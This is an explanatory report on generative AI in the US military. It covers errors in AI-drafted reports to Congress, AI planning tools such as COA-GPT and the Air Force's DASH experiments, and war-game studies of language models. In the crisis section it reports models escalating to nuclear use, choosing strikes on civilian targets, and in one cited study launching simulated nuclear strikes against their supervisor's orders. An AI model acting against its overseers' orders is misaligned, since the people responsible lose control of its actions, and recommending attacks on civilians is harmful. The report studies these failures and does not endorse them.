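Congress required 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020. If the Pentagon wrote that many a year this way, about 1,500 errors a year would get through. These rates are all assumptions, so the table shows how the total changes with them.

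| Wrong claims in the draft | Review catches 50% | Review catches 70% | Review catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 840 | 504 | 84 |
| 3% | 2,520 | 1,512 | 252 |
| 10% | 8,400 | 5,040 | 840 |

Careful review matters as much as a good model. Raising the share of errors that reviewers catch from 70% to 95% leaves fewer errors in the finished reports than switching to a model that makes a third as many.

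Most of the 1,500 errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date in a background paragraph. But if one in 20 concerned a cost, a delay or the number of aircraft fit to fly, Congress would receive about 75 serious errors a year. Congress uses these reports to decide what to fund and to check whether the Pentagon is following the law. Committee staff can look up a law, but on many subjects the Pentagon is the only source of the data, so they can't independently check figures such as the number of working helicopters. A wrong figure may also stay in the reports for years if each one reuses text from the last.

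People make mistakes too, so none of this shows that AI makes the reports worse. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies that compared statements in medical journal articles with the sources they cited. About 25% of the citations had some error, and 12% had a major one, such as a source that did not support the statement. Those articles had human authors and had usually passed expert review. The AI tests used different checks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a fair baseline for human work is clearly well above zero.

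If staff working by hand also got 3% of claims wrong, and review caught the same share of errors, switching to AI would save time and leave the number of errors unchanged. If they got 1% wrong, AI would add about 1,000 errors a year.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of AI errors than of human ones. A tired analyst may copy a number wrongly but rarely cites a book that doesn't exist, as an AI model might. Experienced reviewers have therefore learned to check the numbers, but may not think to check whether a cited book exists.

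### What the official safeguard costs

The main safeguard the Pentagon described at launch was the portal's reminder to double-check everything. This is the right advice, but it leaves each user to decide how to check and how much time to spend on it. Hegseth's launch email also called the tool a "teammate", and people tend to check a trusted teammate's work less closely.

At 12 minutes per claim, checking all 120 claims in a report takes 24 hours. Checking all 1,400 reports would take 33,600 hours a year, the work of about 16 full-time employees. The Pentagon can easily afford that, but finding the time is harder for a short-staffed office with a report due in a few days, and such an office is also the most likely to have used AI.

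Even a complete check of the citations would miss some of the errors in the ship-repair example:

| Error | Does following the citation reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model counted submarines too | Usually not | Rereading the original request |
| It missed an important audit | No | A reviewer who knows the subject |
| It used an outdated or planted page | Only if the reviewer checks the date and publisher | A second, independent source |
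| It misread a table | Yes | – |
| It invented the figure for 2024 | Yes | – |
| It cited the wrong document | Yes | A search for the right one |

Software could do part of the checking. The program that Zhan and colleagues used to verify claims was right 95% of the time on a standard set of general claims and 87% of the time on a set of scientific ones. Suppose it is right 87% of the time on both the true and the false claims in a report to Congress. It would flag about 3.1 of the draft's 3.6 errors, along with about 15 correct claims. An official could then check those 18 claims by hand in under four hours, instead of spending 24 hours on the whole draft, and about 0.5 errors would remain instead of 1.1.

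Real reports would probably be harder to check, because their claims depend on context and their sources may be long or restricted. A checking model may also miss the same kinds of errors that the drafting model makes. But the Pentagon could try this cheaply on old reports whose errors people have already found, and it would also learn how many errors its staff make without AI.

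## What happens when the tools help plan operations?

A wrong figure can do more harm in a plan for an operation than in a report to Congress, because people may act on it within hours and other units will base their own plans on it. A plan can also fail when every fact in it is correct, if it requires more trucks, fuel or time than are available.

### How a staff turns a mission into a plan

Suppose a brigade receives an order to seize a hill and open a road by dawn. Its staff starts with mission analysis. The officers list the tasks in the order and the limits on time, troops and supplies, and work out what else the tasks require, such as a safe route to the hill. Intelligence officers study the terrain and weather and estimate what the enemy will probably do.

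The staff then develops several courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gives four tests for these. Each should be feasible with the available time, space and resources; suitable, meaning it would accomplish the mission; acceptable, meaning the likely gain is worth the cost and risk; and distinguishable, meaning it differs significantly from the other options.

Officers then war-game each option, playing it against the enemy's likely moves and noting where it breaks down. They compare the options, the commander chooses one, and the staff writes an operations order. Each subordinate unit begins its own mission analysis from that order, so any mistake in the order carries over into the unit's planning.

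Military staffs have tried AI at most of these steps. The 101st Airborne Division brigade described earlier used it to write orders. The Army has experimented with generative AI in command exercises and planning events for several years, according to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). In August 2025, the Air Force asked industry about AI for war-gaming that could invent scenarios, respond to players and judge the outcome (Military Times, 2025).

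### Agent Network

The Pentagon's broadest project of this kind is Agent Network, one of the seven projects in Hegseth's January strategy memo. According to the memo, it covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The project started in June 2026 with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department promised rigorous testing but gave no results in the announcement. It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

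That leaves the formal decision with a person, but the agents still influence it. A commander who receives three options can reject them all, but probably won't think of a fourth that the agents left out. Supervising the agents may also be hard. A Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the project said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

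Defense One also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that agents can't do some tasks because a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more computation than the model's answer allows, the model can't work it out and may produce something false. This is a good reason not to rely on a language model alone to plan a convoy timetable, but it is less convincing for an agent that can pass the calculation to ordinary route-planning software.

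Staff at the Army War College found this weakness in May 2025, when they used Donovan, a generative AI system from Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game. Wilcox and Pfaff report that when staff asked Donovan for movement times, its answers were guesses rather than calculations. It was also poor at reasoning about geography. The contract paid for licences but not for further development, so Donovan's performance did not improve. Newer systems can run calculations far more reliably, but a planner still needs to know whether a particular travel time was calculated or guessed.

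### How COA-GPT writes a plan

COA-GPT is one of the few military planning tools whose inner workings are public. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A second version could also read images.

The model first receives a standing prompt that tells it to act as an assistant to military commanders and lists the commands it may give. The prompt also includes a template for the answer and a few sentences of doctrine, which mostly list six forms of maneuver (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks.

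The user then supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and coordinates. The model writes a name for the plan, a short summary of the strategy, and one command for each friendly unit. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The software draws these commands as arrows on a map. The commander comments on the plan in ordinary English, the model revises it, and once the commander approves it, the software runs it in a simulation.

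For the experiment, the simulation was a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, in which the game's siege tanks stood in for Abrams tanks. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The score was

score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats across a bridge − friendly units lost)

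Losing a friendly unit lowers the score by as much as destroying an enemy unit raises it. A plan could therefore lose one friendly unit for every enemy unit destroyed and keep the same score, a trade few commanders would accept. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT and warns against relying too heavily on numbers of this kind, citing the "body count" that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam.

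Goecks and Waytowich had each version write five plans and ran each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Two rounds of feedback raised the scores further and made them more consistent. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy ones. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the human and the other programs could react throughout the battle. A fairer test would have let the model revise its plan during the battle.

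In other ways the test was easy. The enemy mostly stayed in fixed positions at the crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The human feedback was the same two instructions every time. They told the model to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, put only the scout at one bridge and split most of the rest into two groups to attack the artillery. These instructions already contained much of a plan, so some of the improvement came from whoever devised them.

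The 3.4% figure is also less precise than 50 simulations would suggest. The game is mostly deterministic, so running the same plan ten times gives nearly the same result each time. Each average is therefore only slightly more informative than one from running each of the five plans once.

The terrain description gave each bridge a name and coordinates but no weight limit, and the score had no term for fuel or ammunition. The experiment is decent evidence that a 2023 model could turn a written mission into sensible commands within seconds, but it provides very little evidence about whether those commands were logistically feasible.

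In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large field experiment at Fort Irwin in California. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the tool could cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". The article appeared on 24 July, five days before the experiment ended, and contained no results, so the speedup was still an aim.

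Changes since 2024 let leaders at several headquarters show the tool's AI agents what they want by sketching on a shared map. Researchers can also now swap one model for another. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, said that communicating intent to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory also wants to study which skills planners will need once AI does part of their job.

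### A separate model for each step

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a different design, which matches a technique to each step of the process. They don't want a single model to go from order to plan, because a commander couldn't tell where the recommendation came from.

A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the stated and implied tasks. Image-recognition software processes pictures and video from the battlefield. Another model combines enemy doctrine, terrain and the latest sightings into a map of enemy positions, and estimates where unseen units are likely to be. The system then generates courses of action for both sides, war-games them against each other in simulation, and recommends the one with the best chance of success. The commander makes the final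 choice.

The proposed map shows observed enemy units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. This is a sensible safeguard, but it fails if another program copies the map into a briefing without the line styles, because an estimated artillery battery will then look the same as an observed one. The estimates also assume that the enemy follows its own doctrine, and a competent enemy may put its guns somewhere else to exploit that assumption.

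Park and colleagues warn that inaccurate mission analysis makes flawed courses of action much more likely, and say this step needs the most precision. They also claim that, with good data on routes, forces and the enemy, current AI can "generate all possible" options. They didn't build or test the system, so this is only an opinion. It is probably too optimistic, because even a small battalion can combine routes, times and units in more ways than anyone could list.

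### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most striking figures on AI planning come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams write tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, and organisers compare the results with the battle managers' unaided work. The official articles don't say how many of the tools use language models, so the results may not apply to Gemini or ChatGPT.

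DASH 1, in April 2025, tested tools for deciding which actions were possible and permissible against something on the battlefield. Four companies and one Air Force team took part. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reported that crews with the tools decided seven times faster. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. The crews worked without the tools first and then faced similar problems with them, so practice may explain some of the gain. Starting half of the crews with the tools would have removed this doubt.

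In DASH 2, held that summer, seven teams worked on deciding which weapon to use against which target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance".

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, was more cautious in September. The machines had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, in which the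 software picked an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to include such factors.

His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the official article, since people's plans contain errors too. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, the rate one DASH 2 tool reached, 90 of the 300 are invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours. A commander can't use that many options unless software ranks them, and then the ranking matters more than the number of options.

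### Who judged the plans in DASH 3

DASH 3, which began in September 2025, required seven teams to produce complete courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, timing and fuel. American, Canadian and British operators took part. The tasks included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

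The Air Force itself evaluated the plans, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports. Neither account says how many plans there were, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense about several differences between the two sides:

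| | Best AI tool | Human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Time for courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
| Viable plans | 97% | 48% |
| Preparation | The company had standardised the data and translated the written guidance for the software | About 20 pages to read |
| Conditions | Unaffected by pressure | Deliberately stressed, with problems outside their normal training |
| Whose score it is | The best tool's | Typical human performance |

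A human score of 48% seems low for professionals, and the test conditions probably explain much of it. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The scenario also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data that operators know. The test therefore can't show that AI beats experienced staff on the kind of mission they train for. It was not unrealistic, though, because a real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems.

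Reporting only the best tool also makes the software look better. Suppose seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and each wrote 30 plans. The top scorer would get about 93% on average, by luck alone. That much luck could not explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but a fair comparison would use either the average tool or the best human team, and the official article gives neither result.

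It also leaves out how many plans were viable when people worked with a tool, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said that some AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The published times don't show how long it took people to supply the remaining 20%. The solicitation for DASH 3, posted on BidNet Direct, included two questions whose answers would also be useful: how many opportunities for a decision the teams would miss, and how confident operators would be in the solutions.

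The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which General Claude had mentioned after DASH 2. Organisers added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was important to include, while Ohlund said it "wasn't a primary focus". The 97% score therefore doesn't show that the tools could handle clouds.

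Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. As with the agents described earlier, small error rates would compound. If each step independently had a 97% chance of being right, only about 67% of plans would be right throughout.

The Air Force has since linked several planning steps. In May 2026 it ran MASH, an experiment in which one company's tool identified possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the course of action. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six, though the team had also had a week of practice. In July, Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed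 but early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

Another DASH followed that month. Its scenarios included logistics and rules of engagement that changed during the exercise, which makes them more like real planning. Software recorded each run with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force should have the comparison it needs. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for how many plans were viable.

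### A resupply plan that reads well

An invented example shows how these weaknesses can combine. A battalion needs ammunition before it attacks in the morning. The brigade's depot is 120 km away, across a river. The staff gives a model the brigade's order, road data and a list of 20 trucks, and asks for three courses of action.

The staff likes the first plan. The convoy leaves at 23:00, averages 30 km/h, crosses the river by the bridge on the main road and arrives at 03:00. It unloads in two hours and heads home before sunrise at 06:00. The headings are correct, the writing is clear and the times add up.

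| | In the plan | In fact | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Carries 50 tons, according to a 2019 survey | Has carried only 25 tons since a flood this spring | Loaded trucks weigh 35 tons and need a 40 km detour |
| Fuel | Not mentioned | A full tank lasts 300 km | With the detour both ways, the round trip is 320 km |
| Unloading | Two hours | The battalion has one forklift, which needs 24 minutes per truck | Eight hours |

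The bridge rating comes from an official survey, so an officer who checks the citation will find that it supports the plan. But the survey is out of date, and the engineers' newer report is in another folder. Outdated information can also mislead someone reading a report, but here an officer who relies on it would send 35-ton trucks over a bridge that can carry only 25 tons.

The missing fuel limit does no harm at first, because the original round trip is only 240 km, but it becomes a problem when somebody fixes the bridge error. If an officer notices the new rating and only redraws the route, the plan will have 20 trucks running out of fuel 20 km from home. Any correction to a plan may break another part of it, so the staff has to recalculate the whole plan rather than fix one error and leave the rest alone, as an editor can in most reports.

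The unloading time depends on an unstated assumption that the battalion has four forklifts. If it has only one, a convoy that takes the detour and arrives at 04:20 will stand beside the battalion until 12:20, including more than six hours of daylight. Checking each sentence against its source won't reveal the assumption, because no sentence mentions forklifts, but an experienced logistics officer would probably ask about them.

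The other two courses of action don't help, because they use the same bridge. One sends the trucks in two groups half an hour apart, and the other adds an escort. If three plans each had an independent 80% chance of working, at least one would work 99% of the time, but these three would all fail if the trucks couldn't cross the bridge.

Researchers haven't settled how software should handle this. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a system that searches for plans by simulation. The paper lists the best way to group the results for a decision-maker as an open question. COA-GPT's standing prompt requires plans that differ significantly, but Goecks and Waytowich asked for one plan at a time in the experiment, so their results don't show whether the model can produce a varied set.

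Meanwhile the brigade has issued its order. The battalion sets its attack for 07:00 because the ammunition will be there at 03:00, and an artillery unit plans its fire to match. Both orders repeat the arrival time, but neither mentions that it depends on the bridge. When the logistics officer corrects the convoy's order, the other two still have the old time. An AI tool that drafts all three from the same data makes this worse in one respect, because the agreement between them looks like confirmation.

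At 01:00, engineers stop the convoy at the bridge. Officers who had compared the routes themselves would know how long the detour is. They might also remember that an empty truck weighs only 15 tons, so the convoy can take the detour while loaded and return over the bridge, a round trip of 280 km that is just within range. Officers who had only approved a finished text would have to start their analysis then. They could ask the model again, but it would still use the 2019 survey.

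Wilcox and Pfaff make the general point by quoting Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". If people learn by working through a plan, they lose that learning when a tool does the work for them. A commander could check for this quite easily by having officers explain, without the tool, why they chose the route and what would make them give it up.

### What the tools could add

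Supporters of AI planning could fairly answer that a good tool could have saved this convoy. Tired people working by hand also use old surveys and forget about forklifts. In DASH 3, the human planners often forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing documents, whereas "the computer does not forget", as Ohlund put it. A tool with access to the engineers' report could compare every truck's weight with the rating of every bridge on the route. When a rating changed, it could list all the orders that relied on the old one. Finding such conflicts early may be a better use of a language model than writing the plan, because an officer can quickly check a warning about one bridge.

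More options could also help, if they are really different. In Ohlund's example, a bomber could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, intelligence and protection. A staff with 19 minutes will examine two or three of these, while software can examine hundreds, including some the staff would not have considered, and keep the alternatives ready in case the situation changes. A ferry or a helicopter would have been a useful second option for the resupply.

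One argument for using AI in planning is that a staff that gets a usable draft in a minute can spend the rest of the hour war-gaming it. Some evidence suggests that AI helps beginners in particular. In a November 2025 war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College, AI increased the amount of work planners completed and led novices to apply doctrine more deeply, according to Small Wars Journal. This fits the civilian studies in which newcomers gained most, though beginners may also fail to notice when an AI-drafted plan leaves out something it needs, such as a forklift.

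Even Scale AI, which sells Donovan, says that pilot projects in AI war-gaming have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchases. Exercise organizers could supply some of that evidence by planting an outdated bridge rating, a missing fuel limit and a shortage of forklifts in the planning data. Half of the staffs would plan with AI and half without, all in the same number of hours. Judges who didn't know which staffs had used AI could then count the planted problems that reached the final orders and measure how long each staff took to recover when the bridge closed.

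## How do the models behave in simulated crises?

An accurate, feasible plan can still be a bad idea if it would start a bigger war than necessary or break the law. Researchers look for this problem by putting language models into invented conflicts, as advisers or national leaders, and scoring their choices. The models often escalate, though how often depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt. The best-supported finding is that a model often gives different advice when asked the same question again.

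### The experiments of 2024

Many of these tests build on an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One model played eight countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the consequences, and the summary went into the next day's prompt.

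Each country's escalation score came from the points assigned to its actions, which ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. The weights are a judgement, and under them 30 peace offers would offset one nuclear attack.

All five models that Rivera's team tested escalated early, even when the scenario started without a conflict. They escalated suddenly and in no clear pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

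The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that they found the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and shift with the scenario.

The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared human participants with six models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All tended to choose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, with the humans somewhere in the middle. Some escalation is therefore a response to a worsening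 scenario that any player would show, human or model.

### Nuclear games with newer models

The most alarming figures come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

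Payne reports tactical nuclear use (limited strikes on military targets) in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of his scale.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

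Some of these numbers overstate what the models chose. The scale ranks a threat against cities above a limited strike, so the first column seems to count some threats as nuclear use. The game also included random accidents, which replaced 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars were such accidents, and the only deliberate one was Gemini's. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from that two-to-one count.

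Two other results are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with one. It would have seemed restrained if tested only without deadlines. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. The other result is that no model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

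Staffs may also want a model to predict what an enemy will do. Claude's forecasts were fairly close to the opponent's actual move about two-thirds of the time, but it badly misjudged GPT-5.2 as a deadline approached because it expected GPT-5.2's earlier restraint to continue. Claude's opponents were other language models, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would predict a human commander.

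### How much of the escalation comes from the game?

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap in points between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Suppose one side fights an all-out conventional war, worth 100 points, and the other threatens to destroy its opponent's cities, worth 850. If nobody has used a nuclear weapon yet, the threat counts as only 350, a gap of 250. Once somebody has, it counts in full and the gap is 750. After a limited nuclear strike, later threats therefore gain about three times as much territory. The models didn't see these numbers, but they saw the results of every turn.

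Some of the prompts also encourage nuclear escalation. One scenario includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another instructs the leader to consider all options because the alternative is national annihilation. In one game, Claude justified a threat against cities by citing its assigned role as the aggressor and the scenario's line that "this opportunity may not come again". The threat seems at least as likely to reflect the prompt as a preference for nuclear war.

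A small experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) supports this reading. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players manage a border crisis between nuclear powers. The players set their own aims and could write any move they liked. They found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goal, the free choice of moves or the model explains the difference from Payne's results.

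Another explanation is the training text. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been published on how to accept a limited defeat. This explanation is plausible and would fit the missing concessions in Payne's games, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

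The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It asked eight models for advice in 151 invented situations, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, the maker of Donovan. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

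GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between them can't be due to the model alone. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in about 28% of games of that length. GPT-5.2 did so in 64%. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, his scenarios and an opponent that retaliates.

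The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average across all eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. This may reflect real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. But a staff that has a model play the enemy in a war game should expect the choice of enemy to change the result, and can't easily check whether the change is realistic.

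### Strikes on civilians

The law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish between military and civilian targets, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's game to test whether models respect these limits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games of 14 turns, with ten games set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each game one model ran six countries, which took three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which can be lawful to attack.

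| Model | Games with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| Picking at random | Nearly all | 42 | 42 |

The last row is a calculation from the menu, not one of Drinkall's results. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and a sixth of the options on the menu are civilian targets. The models chose these targets much less often than they would have by chance, but an adviser that proposes bombing a hospital even once is alarming. Thirty games per model are enough to show a statistically clear difference between Llama and Gemini, but not to distinguish GPT-4o from either.

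Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a residential city as 221. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stops early would miss the worst choices. These values are only useful for comparison, since the number of people at a target varies with the time of day.

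The region where a crisis was set had little effect overall and no significant effect on civilian strikes. Gemini chose 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, but most other regional differences could be due to chance. The menu of actions probably mattered more, because half the options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression.

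Real targets aren't labelled "refugee camp", and a model is more likely to break the law by overlooking a fact than by choosing an atrocity from a list. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this by turning 136 engagements from wars since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asking nine models for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the law in 92% of the situations where it could have broken it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that run on a laptop did so in only 31% to 38.5%, and compressing them further to save memory made their results much worse. This matters for units that expect to lose their connection and want a model they can run locally.

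Models that mentioned the relevant legal limits more often also complied with them more often, so overlooking those limits is probably a major cause of the violations. A legal adviser could help by listing the protected sites in the prompt. The percentages deserve some caution because three of the tested models also judged the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, and two of those three came first and second.

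Refusal rates were a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude only 8.1%, yet Claude's plans were lawful more often. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none from the former Soviet Union. An officer could therefore be refused help in one war with a request that the same model would answer in another.

### The same question, different answers

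Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore receive opposite advice on whether to choose a nuclear option, and each would see only one answer. Such mixed advice occurred in 21% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model. However, Gemini also recommended nuclear attacks more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of answers.

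A menu might exaggerate the problem by forcing a model to choose between options it rates about equally. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, therefore let five models write their advice freely. Each model answered the same question about a US-China crisis 20 times, and software compared all 190 pairs of answers:

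inconsistency = average over all pairs of (1 − similarity)

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores, the researchers also scored texts they had deliberately altered. Replacing words with synonyms gave 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 as the threshold for a real difference between two answers, and all five models were inconsistent enough to suggest real differences in their advice.

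Lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, should make its answers to the same prompt more consistent. At zero it nearly always picks the likeliest word. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that even at zero, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the advice, which matters because two staff officers will rarely word a question the same way. For most of the models, rewording could cause more variation than the usual randomness. Newer models may cope better with rewording than those tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024, but the five-run test shows that repeated runs can still give different answers.

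### Can users turn the escalation down?

Elbaum and Panter argue that the alarm is premature because users can do a lot to limit escalation themselves. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either the temperature or fewer than 50 words of the roughly 1,800-word prompt. They ran each variant ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
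|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| "Balance objectives" and avoid unintended responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

There were also no nuclear actions with the de-escalation prompt. The unchanged version had produced only about six across ten games with eight countries each (0.08 per country per game), so their absence is encouraging but doesn't prove that they would never happen.

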